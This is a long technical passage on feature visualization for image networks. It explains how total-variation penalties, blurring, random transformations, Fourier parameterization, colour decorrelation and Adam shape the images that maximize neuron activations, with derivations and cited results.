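sign(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) − sign(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ).

On a slope, the two signs are equal and cancel, so the penalty doesn't change the pixel. At a peak, the derivative is 2 regardless of the peak's height. Each step therefore lowers all peaks by the same amount, and the faintest noise disappears first. The derivative is undefined where neighbouring pixels are equal, so implementations usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

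Mahendran and Vedaldi nevertheless preferred β = 2, because β = 1 left isolated spikes in their reconstructions. Max pooling and strides make some pixels affect the activations much more than others, and in two dimensions the total variation of a flat patch depends on the length of its boundary. If we add absolute differences along rows and columns, a 10 × 10 square that differs from its surroundings by 1 has a total variation of 40, whereas a single pixel has only 4. Changing a few influential pixels sharply and leaving the rest flat may therefore produce the required activations with the smallest penalty. With β = 2 the spikes disappeared, but the image looked washed out.

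### Blurring the image

Blurring the image slightly at every step reduces high frequencies without an explicit penalty. One run in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* applied a Gaussian blur of radius 0.3 after each gradient step, multiplied the image by 0.999, and set the 20% of pixels with the smallest values to zero. Yosinski and colleagues (2015) also combined blurring with zeroing pixels that had small values or little effect on the activation.

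Although no penalty appears in the code, a short calculation shows why blurring amounts to an L2 penalty weighted by frequency. A symmetric blur multiplies each Fourier component F(f) by a number h(f), which is 1 for constant brightness and smaller for finer waves. Now consider the penalty

R(x) = ½ Σ (1 − h(f)) · |F(f)|²,

where the sum runs over all frequencies. Its gradient with respect to F(f) is (1 − h(f)) · F(f), so a descent step of size 1 gives

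F(f) − (1 − h(f)) · F(f) = h(f) · F(f),

which is exactly the blurred component.

The step size η scales the activation gradient but not the blur. Together, the two therefore amount to gradient ascent on L(x) − (1/η)R(x), so halving the step size doubles the effective penalty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune saw this when they lowered the step size and blurred slightly more. Many classes never reached 99% probability, but some of the images became clearer.

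A simple blur shows how differently this treats different frequencies. Suppose each pixel in the row keeps 0.9 of its value and takes 0.05 from each neighbour. Then

h(f) = 0.9 + 0.1 cos(2πf),

with f in cycles per pixel. For the alternating pattern, h is 0.8, and 100 blurs reduce it to practically nothing. A wave that repeats every 8 pixels has h ≈ 0.971 and keeps 5% of its strength, while a wave with one cycle across the whole row keeps 99.6%.

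During optimization, the activation gradient keeps adding back what the blur removes. If it adds the same amount g at every step, the component settles at g/(1 − h), where h is the fraction of the component that each blur keeps. This is 5g for the alternating pattern, 34g for the 8-pixel wave and about 25,000g for the single cycle. Blurring the image therefore limits fine detail without eliminating it, while blurring only the gradient sets no such limit.

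This blur is also what a gradient step on the squared-difference penalty does. The step replaces xᵢ with

xᵢ + 2ηλ(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁ − 2xᵢ),

which is the same filter when 2ηλ = 0.05. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise identify Gaussian blurring with a penalty on the squared image gradient. For a gentle Gaussian blur of width σ, 1 − h(f) is approximately 2π²σ²f², so the cost grows with the square of the frequency. Blurring therefore erases real edges for the same reason that squared differences do.

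### Choosing the strength

The right λ depends on the scale of both terms. Mahendran and Vedaldi first normalized their matching error so that it would lie between 0 and about 1 near the solution, then chose λ so that the penalty on a typical image would also be about 1. If an image has N pixels and its brightness changes by about d from one pixel to the next, the penalty is roughly Nd^β, which suggests

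λ ≈ 1/(Nd^β).

They suggest setting d to about 1% of the largest pixel value. For a 224 × 224 grey image with values up to 1, this gives a penalty of about 5 with β = 2 and about 500 with β = 1. A value of λ copied from code that uses the other exponent could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100. In feature visualization, activations have no common scale, so one would also multiply λ by a typical activation of the target.

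Mahendran and Vedaldi tried penalty weights of 0.5, 5 and 50 on the 20 successive operations of an AlexNet-style network. They chose 0.5 for the first six operations, 5 for the next six and 50 for the rest. At the first convolution, raising the weight from 0.5 to 50 increased the matching error from 10.0% to 40.8%. At the final output, the error rose only from 5.3% to 8.5%, and they chose 50 although 0.5 gave the better match. With a much weaker penalty, the image reproduced the activations very accurately but barely resembled a photograph. They preferred to judge the images by eye, because minimizing the error would not select for legible ones.

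When λ is too small, the activation is high but the image is still grainy. When it is too large, the activation barely rises and the image loses detail. Penalizing absolute differences too strongly produces flat patches with sharp borders, while too strong a penalty on squared differences or too much blurring produces a soft haze. Recording L(x) and λR(x) separately during the run helps, because their sum doesn't show which one dominates. Trying values of λ a factor of ten apart usually finds the useful range quickly.

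### Edges and fine texture

The main objection to all these methods is that, as *Feature Visualization* notes, they discourage legitimate high-frequency features such as edges along with noise. Using absolute differences partly avoids this problem, since a single edge then adds little to the penalty. But texture consists of many edges close together, and the four-pixel stripes in the table have a penalty of 55 under either exponent. If the target detects fur or wire mesh, the penalty discourages the pattern the researcher wants to see.

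One reply is to replace the ordinary blur with a bilateral filter, which Tyka introduced to feature visualization in 2016. It averages each pixel with its neighbours, but gives little weight to neighbours with very different values:

x′(p) = (1/W) Σ_q exp(−‖p − q‖²/2σₛ²) · exp(−(x(p) − x(q))²/2σᵣ²) · x(q).

Here p and q are pixel positions, W makes the weights add up to one, σₛ sets the width of the blur, and σᵣ sets how large a difference in pixel value counts as an edge. With σᵣ = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 reduces a neighbour's weight only to 61%, so faint noise averages out. Across an edge of height 1, the weight is nearly zero, so the edge stays sharp.

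But the same rule also preserves strong noise. If neighbouring pixels already alternate between 0 and 1, the filter treats every boundary as an edge, so filtering has to start early, before the noise grows. It still removes faint texture. *Feature Visualization* describes the filter as only slightly better than ordinary blurring, and Baust and colleagues object that its contrast parameters need adjusting.

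Baust and colleagues instead propose a Sobolev filter, for which

h(f) = 1/(1 + γ(2πf)²),

where γ sets the strength. When the blur comes after the gradient step, it also weakens the new gradient, and the effective penalty on each component becomes proportional to (1 − h)/h. For the Sobolev filter this is exactly γ(2πf)², whereas for a Gaussian it grows exponentially with f². The Sobolev filter is therefore much gentler on the finest detail. In their images of VGG19's "king crab" class, it produced crisper details than a Gaussian filter of the same size. This is a visual comparison by the method's inventors, but the mathematics gives a good reason to expect the result.

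Another option is to weaken the penalty during the run. A strong penalty at first lets the broad shapes form, and a weaker one later lets edges and texture develop around them. But the noise can also return. In the blurring example, the alternating pattern settled at 5g, so five steps without blur would double it. Reducing the penalty gradually and stopping soon after the real detail appears is therefore safer.

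None of these refinements gives the picture a sensible overall layout, because penalties on neighbouring pixels affect only local statistics. Nguyen and colleagues observe that images made this way for "bell pepper" may show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper.

### Recent use

These penalties are still in use, usually as one part of a larger recipe. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last pooled activations of a ResNet-18 classifier and visualized its features by maximizing

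φₗ(x) − λ_L2 ‖x‖² − λ_TV TV(x),

where φₗ is the activation of feature l and TV is total variation with β = 1. The L2 term discourages large pixel values, and the TV term discourages sharp changes between neighbours. For one feature, the image developed from noise through circular shapes into objects with the characteristic texture of a golf ball. Total variation evidently doesn't have to erase texture when the target responds strongly to it. But Flovik also shifted, scaled and rotated the image at random, so the result doesn't show how much the penalties contributed. The same formulas can be applied to arrays other than pixels, such as the latent image in a diffusion model.

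Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026), in *Hypersolid*, used feature inversion to examine a network trained without labels. They penalized total variation with a weight of 2 and applied a Gaussian blur of width 0.5 every 50 steps. The reconstructions kept the composition of the original photographs but lost much of the fine detail, and they inferred that the network had discarded it. The penalties could also have caused this loss, since they remove fine detail whether or not the network retains it. Applied to DINO, another network trained without labels, the same procedure gave more realistic images with more repeated objects. The penalties therefore can't explain the difference between the networks, but they may explain some of the detail missing from both.

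## Transforming the image at random during optimization

A frequency penalty suppresses fine detail, whether it is noise or real texture such as fur. Transformation robustness instead relies on the fact that noise often stops activating the target when the image moves slightly. Before each step, the optimization shifts, rotates, rescales or crops the image at random, so a pattern reliably raises the objective only if the target still responds to it after these changes. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after it moves by three pixels or tilts by two degrees, but noise that depends on which pixel lies under which filter loses its effect.

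### The averaged objective

Let τ be a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set. The optimization now looks for

x* = argmaxₓ E_τ[L(τ(x))],

where E_τ is the average over the set. For each transformation, the chain rule carries the gradient back to the original image. If τ shifts the image three pixels to the right, one computes the gradient for the shifted image and moves it three pixels to the left before adding it.

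Averaging over every possible transformation would take far too long, so each step uses a sample of K transformations:

g = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓL(τₖ(x)).

This estimate is correct on average for any K. If the samples are independent, its variance falls in proportion to 1/K, while the computation grows in proportion to K. One sample per step is often enough because each step is small and uses a new transformation, so the effects of the transformations average out over the run. In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) varied the number of randomly recoloured copies per step. One or two gave satisfactory images, and using more improved them only slightly.

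The program has to sample new random transformations at every step, and separately for each copy of the image. The rotation code in a PyTorch tutorial, *Feature visualisation* (2018), does neither. It makes four copies of the image but chooses one angle and one scale during setup and uses them for all four, so averaging over the copies is no better than using one.

A high average also doesn't guarantee a high response to every transformed copy. An image that produces an activation of 20 at one of 16 shifts and 0 at the others averages 1.25, which is higher than the average for an image that produces 1 at every shift. Random transformations lower the average activation of such fragile images but don't rule them out.

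### Jitter in DeepDream

Jitter, a random shift of the image, is the oldest and simplest of these transformations. *Feature Visualization* credits it to the Google engineers behind DeepDream. Their first post, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), mentions only the need for a constraint such as correlation between neighbouring pixels, but jitter appears in the code they released two weeks later with *DeepDream* (2015).

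The notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* lists the random offset among a few "simple tricks" for getting good images. Each step shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in either direction along each axis, computes the gradient, adds it, and shifts the image back. Pixels pushed off one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so none are lost, but the network's input has a seam where the two edges meet. The 65 offsets per axis give 4,225 possible shifts. A run with the default settings takes ten steps at each of four image sizes, so it samples at most 40 of them.

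### What the shifts remove

A short derivation shows what jitter does to high frequencies. It is idealized, because it assumes that near the current image the response is linear, L(x) = w · x, with the same weights w for every shift. Averaging over J equally likely shifts, each one pixel further than the last, then replaces w with the average of J shifted copies of itself. If w contains a wave with a frequency of f cycles per pixel, each one-pixel shift turns the wave's phase by 2πf. The average multiplies the strength of the wave by

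|(1/J) Σⱼ exp(2πifj)| = |sin(πfJ) / (J sin(πf))|,

where j runs from 0 to J − 1. With J = 16, the factor is 0 for the finest wave, which alternates from one pixel to the next. It is about 0.06 for a wave that repeats every 5 pixels, 0.64 for one that repeats every 32, and 0.96 for one that repeats every 100. The effect is the same as blurring the gradient with a flat window 16 pixels wide.

The factor for the finest wave is exactly zero only when J is even. With DeepDream's 65 offsets, it is 1/65, which is still negligible.

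In a real network, the assumption of fixed weights fits the part of the gradient that is tied to the pixel grid. In the strided layer whose gradient runs 2, 1, 2, 1, each pixel receives a gradient of 2 in eight of the 16 shifts and 1 in the other eight, so every pixel's gradient averages 1.5. If several layers together shrink the image by a factor of 8, the pattern repeats every 8 pixels, and 16 shifts still average it out completely. If the network shrinks the image by a factor of 32, there are 32 alignments along each axis, and 16 shifts cover only half of them.

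One might expect the same averaging to blur real edges, since a sharp edge also contains high frequencies. But the weights don't stay fixed for a channel that applies the same filter at every position. When the edge moves by j pixels, the neurons that respond to it change too, and the gradient moves along with the edge. Writing Sⱼ for a shift by j pixels and w(x) for the gradient at image x, we have

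w(Sⱼx) = Sⱼw(x).

Shifting the gradient back gives w(x) again for any value of j, so the edge is the same in every sampled gradient and stays sharp in the average. This is only approximately true in a network with strides and image borders, but it explains how jitter can suppress the checkerboard without suppressing edges.

By the same argument, jitter alone can't remove noise that the target responds to at every position. Suppose a channel subtracts each pixel from the next, sets negative differences to zero and adds up the rest. A single edge from 0 to 1 gives a response of 1, while a row of 224 pixels alternating between 0 and 1 gives about 112 at every shift.

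Rotation and scaling help partly because the transformed pixels usually fall between the original ones. Many implementations interpolate their values by taking a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels. In the alternating row, every point halfway between two pixels gets a value of 0.5, so sampling only at those points removes the pattern. If all offsets between pixels are equally likely, the response to the row falls from 112 to 56 on average. The single edge spreads over one extra pixel, but its total rise is still 1, so the response to it doesn't change. The average response to the noise is therefore still 56 times the response to the edge. This may be why *Feature Visualization* found that even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a more general regularizer for high frequencies.

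Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, also found that transformations left some noise. They visualized small convolutional networks that controlled simulated robot arms. Of the simple regularizers they tried, random scaling and jitter combined with a Gaussian blur worked best, but some high-frequency patterns remained, which they attributed to strided convolutions. They ran only 20 steps, so the result may not hold for longer runs.

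Their procedure also differs from the averaged objective because it starts each step from the scaled and shifted image left by the previous step, while DeepDream moves the image back. The changes therefore accumulate, and every rescaling can soften the image a little more. Transforming only a copy of the image avoids this.

### The 2017 sequence

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues applied the following transformations in this order at every step. They say they padded the image to avoid edge artifacts; the other purposes in the table follow from how the operations work.

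| Operation | Size | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Pad | 16 pixels | artifacts at the edges of the image |
| Jitter | up to 16 pixels | patterns that depend on their alignment with the strides |
| Scale | by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 | patterns that work only at one exact size |
| Rotate | by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5 | patterns that depend on exact pixel rows and columns |
| Jitter again | up to 8 pixels | alignments that the earlier operations left in place |
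| Crop | the padding | a margin in the image that the network receives |

The padding has to be fairly wide because rotation moves the corners most. Rotating a 224 × 224 pixel image by 5 degrees about its centre moves each corner by about 14 pixels.

The two jitters have different effects because the rotation comes between them. The first changes which part of the picture lies at the centre of rotation, and the second changes where the rotated picture lands on the network's grid. Two jitters also suppress medium frequencies better than one. If we treat them as shifts among 16 and 8 equally likely positions and ignore the operations between them, the factors by which they weaken a wave multiply. A wave that repeats about every 11 pixels then keeps 22% of its strength after the first jitter and 7% after both, while a wave that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 95% after both.

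There are 55 combinations of scale and angle, so in a run of 2,560 steps, the length Olah and colleagues used, each comes up about 47 times on average. A single sample per step therefore covers the rotations and scales thoroughly, although it can't cover every combination of them with every shift.

### The cost in activation

An image that has to work under many transformations generally can't excite the target as strongly as one made for a single alignment. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports a measurement of this difference on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. Fel, Boissin and colleagues optimized class logits in Fourier space, following the method of Olah and colleagues, with and without random transformations.

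| Fourier method on FlexiViT | Logit | FID |
|---|---|---|
| With transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Both sets pass through Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which turns each image into a list of features. One then calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set, and the distance is

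FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower values are better. Two identical sets have an FID of 0, so both values in the table are poor, although the transformations clearly helped.

Fel and colleagues compared their visualizations with photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They used 500 visualizations for their main scores, which is few for estimating the covariance of the many features FID normally uses. Small samples tend to inflate FID, so the difference between two sets of the same size is more informative than either score alone. FID also doesn't measure whether an image shows what the target detects, so a realistic photograph of the wrong object could score well.

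The fall in the logit from 12.4 to 3.22 is harder to judge. Some of the lost activation presumably came from noise, which the transformations were meant to remove. But the logit would also fall if the transformations destroyed a pattern the network uses. The experiment also removed all the transformations at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

A second test in the same paper examined two transformations, random crops of about a quarter of the image and added noise, using MACO, which optimizes only the phases. Removing the crops raised the logit from 5.05 to 8.18 and worsened FID from 208.1 to 299.2. Removing the noise as well raised the logit to 11.7 and FID to 324.5. The crops made the larger difference to FID, though the effect of the noise might have been larger if the researchers had removed it first.

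### Stronger transformations for transformers

Fel and colleagues describe it as common knowledge that deeper networks need more and larger transformations. Two projects on vision transformers changed the image's colours as well as moving it.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi and colleagues applied jitter, then a random colour change, then random noise, and summed the objective over several transformed copies at each step. They also penalized total variation. The colour change, ColorShift, multiplies each colour channel by a random factor and adds a random constant. The factor is e raised to a power between −1 and 1, so it can reduce the contrast to 37% or increase it to 272%. The noise is Gaussian and differs for every pixel. They call adding it Gaussian smoothing, although it doesn't blur the image.

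Adding noise may seem a strange way to get rid of noise. What it smooths is the objective. For a linear response it changes nothing on average, because random noise ε with a mean of zero gives

E[w · (x + ε)] = w · x.

Suppose the response oscillates as sin(kt) when the image moves a distance t in some direction. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the image multiplies this oscillation, on average, by exp(−k²s²/2). With s = 1, a rapid oscillation with k = 3 shrinks to about 1% of its original size, while a slow one with k = 0.3 keeps 96%. The optimization therefore no longer benefits from a narrow peak that a slight change to the image would miss. Jitter complements noise because it can weaken fine patterns even where the response is linear.

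These additions have limits, because the noise in the images for queries, keys and values remained even with all of them.

Plug-In Inversion applies a similar idea to whole classes and drops the explicit penalties. It combines jitter and ColorShift with two procedures that control the layout. Centering starts with a small patch in the middle of the image and gradually adds a border of random noise around it. Zoom starts at a low resolution and enlarges the image in stages. To produce a 224 × 224 pixel image, the method starts with 28 × 28 random pixels. The first stage enlarges them to 42 × 42 and adds a border to reach 56 × 56. The seventh stage reaches the full size.

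Centering and zoom address a side effect of networks that respond to an object wherever it appears. Ghiasi and colleagues found that most of the recognizable content scattered to the edges without centering, and that the object split apart there without zoom. They showed both effects on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is easier to visualize than an ordinary one.

On the same network, ColorShift made the strength of the total-variation penalty much less important. Without ColorShift, a small weight left noise and a large one blurred the image, but adding it made the images look similar across the whole range of weights and kept them recognizable even with no penalty. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the random colours prevent the optimization from reaching a high score through colour alone, so it has to produce shapes. They also tried random flips, crops, milder colour changes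 and conversion to grey, and found ColorShift the strongest.

The Plug-In Inversion paper compares its method with DeepDream by generating one image per class with each and classifying the results with a range of other networks. It also reports the Inception score, which is high when a classifier is confident about each image and the set covers many classes.

| Network visualized | Method | Correct class | Inception score |
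|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32, a vision transformer | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 28.17 |
| ViT B-32 | DeepDream | 35.2% | 2.72 |
| ResMLP 36, a network without attention or large convolutions | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 6.79 |
| ResMLP 36 | DeepDream | 51.3% | 3.27 |

The gain is large for the transformer. For ResMLP the average accuracy is about the same, because most networks did better on the Plug-In images but a few classified the DeepDream images much better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the transformations, since the methods also differ in their penalties and in how the image grows. But Ghiasi and colleagues used the same settings for dozens of networks, which is an advantage over penalties that need retuning for each network.

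The procedure requires 89,600 passes through the network for one image (seven stages of 400 steps, with 32 copies per step), compared with 2,560 for the 2017 sequence at one copy per step. The early stages need less computation per pass because their images are smaller, and using fewer copies would reduce the total while working nearly as well. The colours are also unnatural. Ghiasi and colleagues could improve them by using the finished image as the starting point for DeepInversion, a method that matches statistics stored in certain convolutional networks. This option isn't available for transformers, which lack those statistics.

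### The bias that transformations introduce

Using a transformation assumes that the target should respond the same way before and after it. When that assumption is wrong, the optimization produces a compromise. Consider a unit that detects a thin line 100 pixels long at an exact angle. Rotating the line by 5 degrees about its middle moves each end by more than 4 pixels, which may be enough for the line to miss the unit's filter. The image that activates the unit most on average could then contain a thicker line, or several lines fanned out around the preferred angle. A researcher might conclude that the unit tolerates a range of angles when the rotation produced that range.

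Random scaling can make a unit that prefers one texture size appear to respond to several. Random flips would make a detector of left-facing heads appear to detect heads facing either way, because half the copies would be mirrored, and optimizing those favours right-facing heads in the original image. ColorShift can hide a preference for red, so colours in images made with it are poor evidence of what the target detects.

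Position matters most when the target is a single neuron, because a channel can still respond to a shifted edge through a neighbouring neuron. For a single neuron, the idealized derivation applies to the edge as well as to the checkerboard, and jitter of 16 pixels may smear a pattern that must stay in one place to activate the neuron. The optimization might also fill the area with copies of the pattern so that one always lands in the right place. Small random crops encourage the same repetition in images of whole classes, since every crop has to contain evidence for the class.

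The simplest precaution is to leave out any transformation that changes the property being studied. To study orientation, for instance, one can drop the rotations and keep the jitter. It also helps to rotate the finished image through a range of angles and record the activation at each. If an image optimized without rotation loses half its activation at 3 degrees, the usual range of 5 degrees is too wide for that target.

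## Optimizing in Fourier space with decorrelated colours

Frequency penalties and random transformations both change which image scores highest. Other methods change the steps that the optimization takes without changing any image's score. The simplest ones filter the gradient before adding it to the image. The Fourier parameterization developed from them and is now the default in Lucid, the open-source library that Olah and colleagues released with *Feature Visualization*.

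### Filtering the gradient

In the earlier example, blurring the image held the amplitude of the finest wave at 5g, where g is the amount the activation gradient adds each step. Applying the same blur to the gradient instead adds 0.8g per step, so the wave reaches 80g after 100 steps and 800g after 1,000. With either method, a wave with a single cycle across the image reaches almost 100g after 100 steps. Blurring the gradient therefore needs a much stronger filter to make a visible difference, and it only delays fine detail.

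*Feature Visualization* credits gradient blurring to class visualizations that Audun Øygard published in 2015. But his later notebook, *deepdraw mixing classes*, blurs the image itself, applying a Gaussian blur after adding the gradient. The blur's width shrinks from 2.5 pixels at the start of the run to 0.304 at the end. One blur leaves a wave that repeats every 8 pixels with 15% of its strength at the start and 97% at the end, so broad shapes form before fine ones. In *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), Øygard also describes blurring between iterations as a smoothness prior. Tyka's *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016) credits him and Kyle McDonald as among the first to use such filters as image regularizers. On this evidence, his method belongs with the frequency penalties, although the original 2015 code may have differed.

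Mordvintsev's 2016 method filters the gradient. The notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, reposted by izgzhen (2018), calls the method Laplacian Pyramid Gradient Normalization. A Laplacian pyramid splits an image, or in this case a gradient, into bands of coarser and finer detail. The program blurs the gradient with a 5 × 5 filter and keeps every second pixel along each axis. It then enlarges this small copy to the original size and subtracts it from the original, which leaves only the finest detail. Repeating this on the small copy gives the next band. Four rounds give four bands of detail and a small, blurred remainder. The program divides each of these five arrays by its root-mean-square value and adds them back together, enlarging the coarser ones as it goes.

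Suppose the arrays have typical values of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, from finest to coarsest. The division brings them all to 1, so the finest band is no longer 16 times as strong as the coarsest. Each band covers roughly one octave, and photographs have about the same energy in every octave, so the normalized step has roughly the spectrum of a photograph, whatever the spectrum of the original gradient. This may be why the method produces "smooth and colorful visuals at low cost", as bapoczos writes in *deep-dream-tensorflow*. One drawback is that the division makes a band containing only faint noise as strong as the others.

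Mordvintsev found that normalizing the frequencies of the gradient changed the images radically. According to the credits in *Feature Visualization*, Olah then reinterpreted the method as gradient descent with adaptive step sizes in different coordinates.

### Filters as changes of coordinates

The connection is the equivalence introduced earlier: if x = Az for a fixed matrix A, a gradient step in z moves the image by Δx = η · AAᵀ∇L. For a small step, the objective changes by

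∇L · Δx = η‖Aᵀ∇L‖²,

which is never negative. The step may point in a very different direction from the pixel gradient, but it still leads uphill. If A is invertible, the gain is zero only where ∇L itself is zero, which is why the maxima stay where they were.

A gradient blur that multiplies each wave by h(f) corresponds to a matrix A that multiplies it by √h(f). For example, if the blur multiplies a wave by 1/4, A multiplies it by 1/2. The gradient with respect to that wave's coordinate is then half as large, and A halves the resulting step again when mapping it back to the image, so the wave changes by a quarter as much. *Feature Visualization* describes this as stretching the high-frequency directions of image space so that moving along them takes longer.

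Mordvintsev's normalization doesn't correspond to any single A, because its divisors change at every step. But it raises the same question of which directions the optimizer should move in quickly and which slowly. *Feature Visualization* suggests, as a good first guess, using coordinates in which the data are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Pixels are poor coordinates by this standard, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. The optimizer can easily change one pixel without changing its neighbours, but such isolated differences are rare in photographs.

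### Why Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated

Fourier coefficients meet the first requirement whenever the statistics of the images are the same at every position. The reason is easiest to see in a row of M pixels that wraps around at the ends. Shifting the row by one pixel multiplies the coefficient F(u) by exp(−2πiu/M). It therefore multiplies the product F(u)F(v)*, where * marks the complex conjugate, by exp(−2πi(u − v)/M). The covariance of two coefficients is the average of this product over many images, after subtracting the average image from each. If every position has the same statistics, shifting all the images can't change the average, so

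E[F(u)F(v)*] = exp(−2πi(u − v)/M) · E[F(u)F(v)*].

When u and v are different frequencies, the exponential isn't 1, and the equation can hold only if the covariance is zero.

Photographs satisfy the assumption only approximately, because they don't wrap around and the sky is usually at the top. *Feature Visualization* also calls the coefficients independent, but this argument shows only that they are uncorrelated. An edge forms only where waves of many frequencies line up, so in photographs the phases at different frequencies depend on one another even if the coefficients are uncorrelated.

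The other requirement is equal variance. Fourier magnitudes in photographs fall roughly as 1/f, so one can write F(f) = z(f)/f and optimize z. For a typical photograph, z then has about the same magnitude at all frequencies.

### The algorithm in code

ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapted Lucid's Fourier code into a short program. For an image of width w and height h, it works as follows.

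1. Draw the real and imaginary parts of every coefficient z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, separately for each of three colour coordinates.
2. Multiply each coefficient by √(wh) / max(f, 1/max(w, h)), where f is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform and divide the result by 4.
4. Multiply the three colour coordinates at each pixel by a 3 × 3 matrix to get red, green and blue.
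5. Apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−y)), to every value y, so that all colours lie between 0 and 1.
6. Transform the image at random, run it through the network, and backpropagate the objective to the coefficients.
7. Update the coefficients and return to step 2.

Constant brightness has a frequency of 0, so the maximum in step 2 is needed to prevent division by zero. It gives constant brightness the same scale as a wave with one cycle across the picture. The factor √(wh) compensates for the inverse transform, which divides by the number of pixels. The 4 only sets the overall scale.

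A real-valued image can be described by half of its Fourier coefficients, because each of the others is the complex conjugate of one in that half. A 224 × 224 image therefore takes 151,872 adjustable numbers, a few of them redundant, compared with 150,528 colour values. The optimization can still reach any image, including pure noise, except those with pixel values of exactly 0 or 1.

For a square image, these formulas imply that a coefficient of size z adds a wave of amplitude z/(2k) to its colour coordinate, where k is the number of cycles across the image. At the start, the waves add up to a typical deviation of only about 0.02, which the colour matrix and the sigmoid reduce to about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white, so the run begins with an almost uniform grey image, whereas many pixel-based runs begin with visible noise.

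The sigmoid keeps the colours valid without clipping, but it makes the mapping nonlinear. Its slope is 0.25 at mid-grey and 0.0475 at a value of 0.95. Plain gradient ascent multiplies by this slope twice, once when computing the gradient for the coefficients and once when converting the updated coefficients back to pixels, so a nearly white pixel changes about 4% as fast as a grey one. The formula with AAᵀ therefore describes only small steps around the current image. The sigmoid can also create fine detail from coarse waves. For example, it turns a smooth wave between −10 and 10 into black and white stripes with fairly sharp borders.

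Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, has the same defaults: an initial standard deviation of 0.01, scaling by 1/f, decorrelated colours and a sigmoid.

### Decorrelating the colours

The Fourier transform removes correlations between positions, but red, green and blue still tend to rise and fall together. Let Σ be the 3 × 3 covariance matrix of the colours in the training images. If three colour coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, multiplying them by a matrix M gives colours with covariance MMᵀ. One therefore needs an M for which

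MMᵀ = Σ.

*Feature Visualization* says that its method uses a Cholesky decomposition, which finds a solution with zeros above the diagonal. The code contains a different solution:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Blue | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.03 |

A programmer who tried to reproduce the method noticed the mismatch and asked about it in a 2020 forum thread, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*. The matrix's name in Lucid, "color_correlation_svd_sqrt", suggests a singular value decomposition. This decomposition of Σ gives three perpendicular directions in colour space and the variance along each. Multiplying each direction by the square root of its variance gives the columns of M. The columns in the table are perpendicular to one another up to rounding, which is consistent with this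 account.

Coordinate 1 changes brightness, coordinate 2 shifts the balance between red and blue, and coordinate 3 shifts it between green and magenta. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives a correlation of 0.91 between red and green and between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue. Before using the matrix, the code divides it by 0.462, the length of its longest column, which changes only the overall scale.

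Suppose the gradient at a pixel is positive for red and zero for green and blue. A gradient ascent step in pixel space would change only the red value. Plain gradient ascent in the decorrelated coordinates multiplies the gradient by MMᵀ, so for every unit of red it also adds 0.91 units of green and 0.82 of blue. The pixel mostly gets brighter, with a slight red tint. Strong colours can still develop if the gradient keeps pointing towards them, but more slowly.

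Brightness changes faster than colour because each colour direction is scaled by the square root of its variance, not because the correlations are removed. The tutorial *Feature visualisation* omits this scaling. It finds its colour directions by principal component analysis of CIFAR-10 and multiplies by the matrix of directions, M, alone. These directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so MMᵀ is the identity matrix and plain gradient ascent takes exactly the same steps as it would in red, green and blue.

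### The effect of Adam

Plain gradient ascent strongly favours low frequencies in this parameterization. Suppose the image gradient is equally strong for a wave of 1 cycle per picture and a wave of 32 cycles. The 1/f scaling makes the gradient with respect to the finer wave's coefficient 32 times smaller than the coarser wave's, then shrinks the resulting change in the image by another factor of 32. The coarser wave therefore grows 32² = 1,024 times as fast.

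Olah and colleagues instead used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each adjustable number. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes a step of

Δz = η · m/√v,

apart from small corrections. If the gradient holds steady at some value g, then m = g and √v = |g|, so the step is η in the uphill direction however large g is. The 1/f scaling then affects the image only once, when the program converts coefficients into waves, and the coarser wave grows 32 times as fast. With the learning rate of η = 0.05 used for *Feature Visualization*, a step in ryanholbrook's code adds 0.025 to the amplitude of the 1-cycle wave and 0.0008 to that of the 32-cycle wave.

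The table gives the ratio of the coarse wave's growth to the fine wave's for steady gradients.

| Method | Equal gradients | Fine wave's gradient ten times stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent on pixels | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 |
| Plain ascent on unscaled Fourier coefficients | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 |
| Plain ascent on coefficients scaled by 1/f | 1,024 : 1 | 102 : 1 |
| Adam on unscaled Fourier coefficients | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
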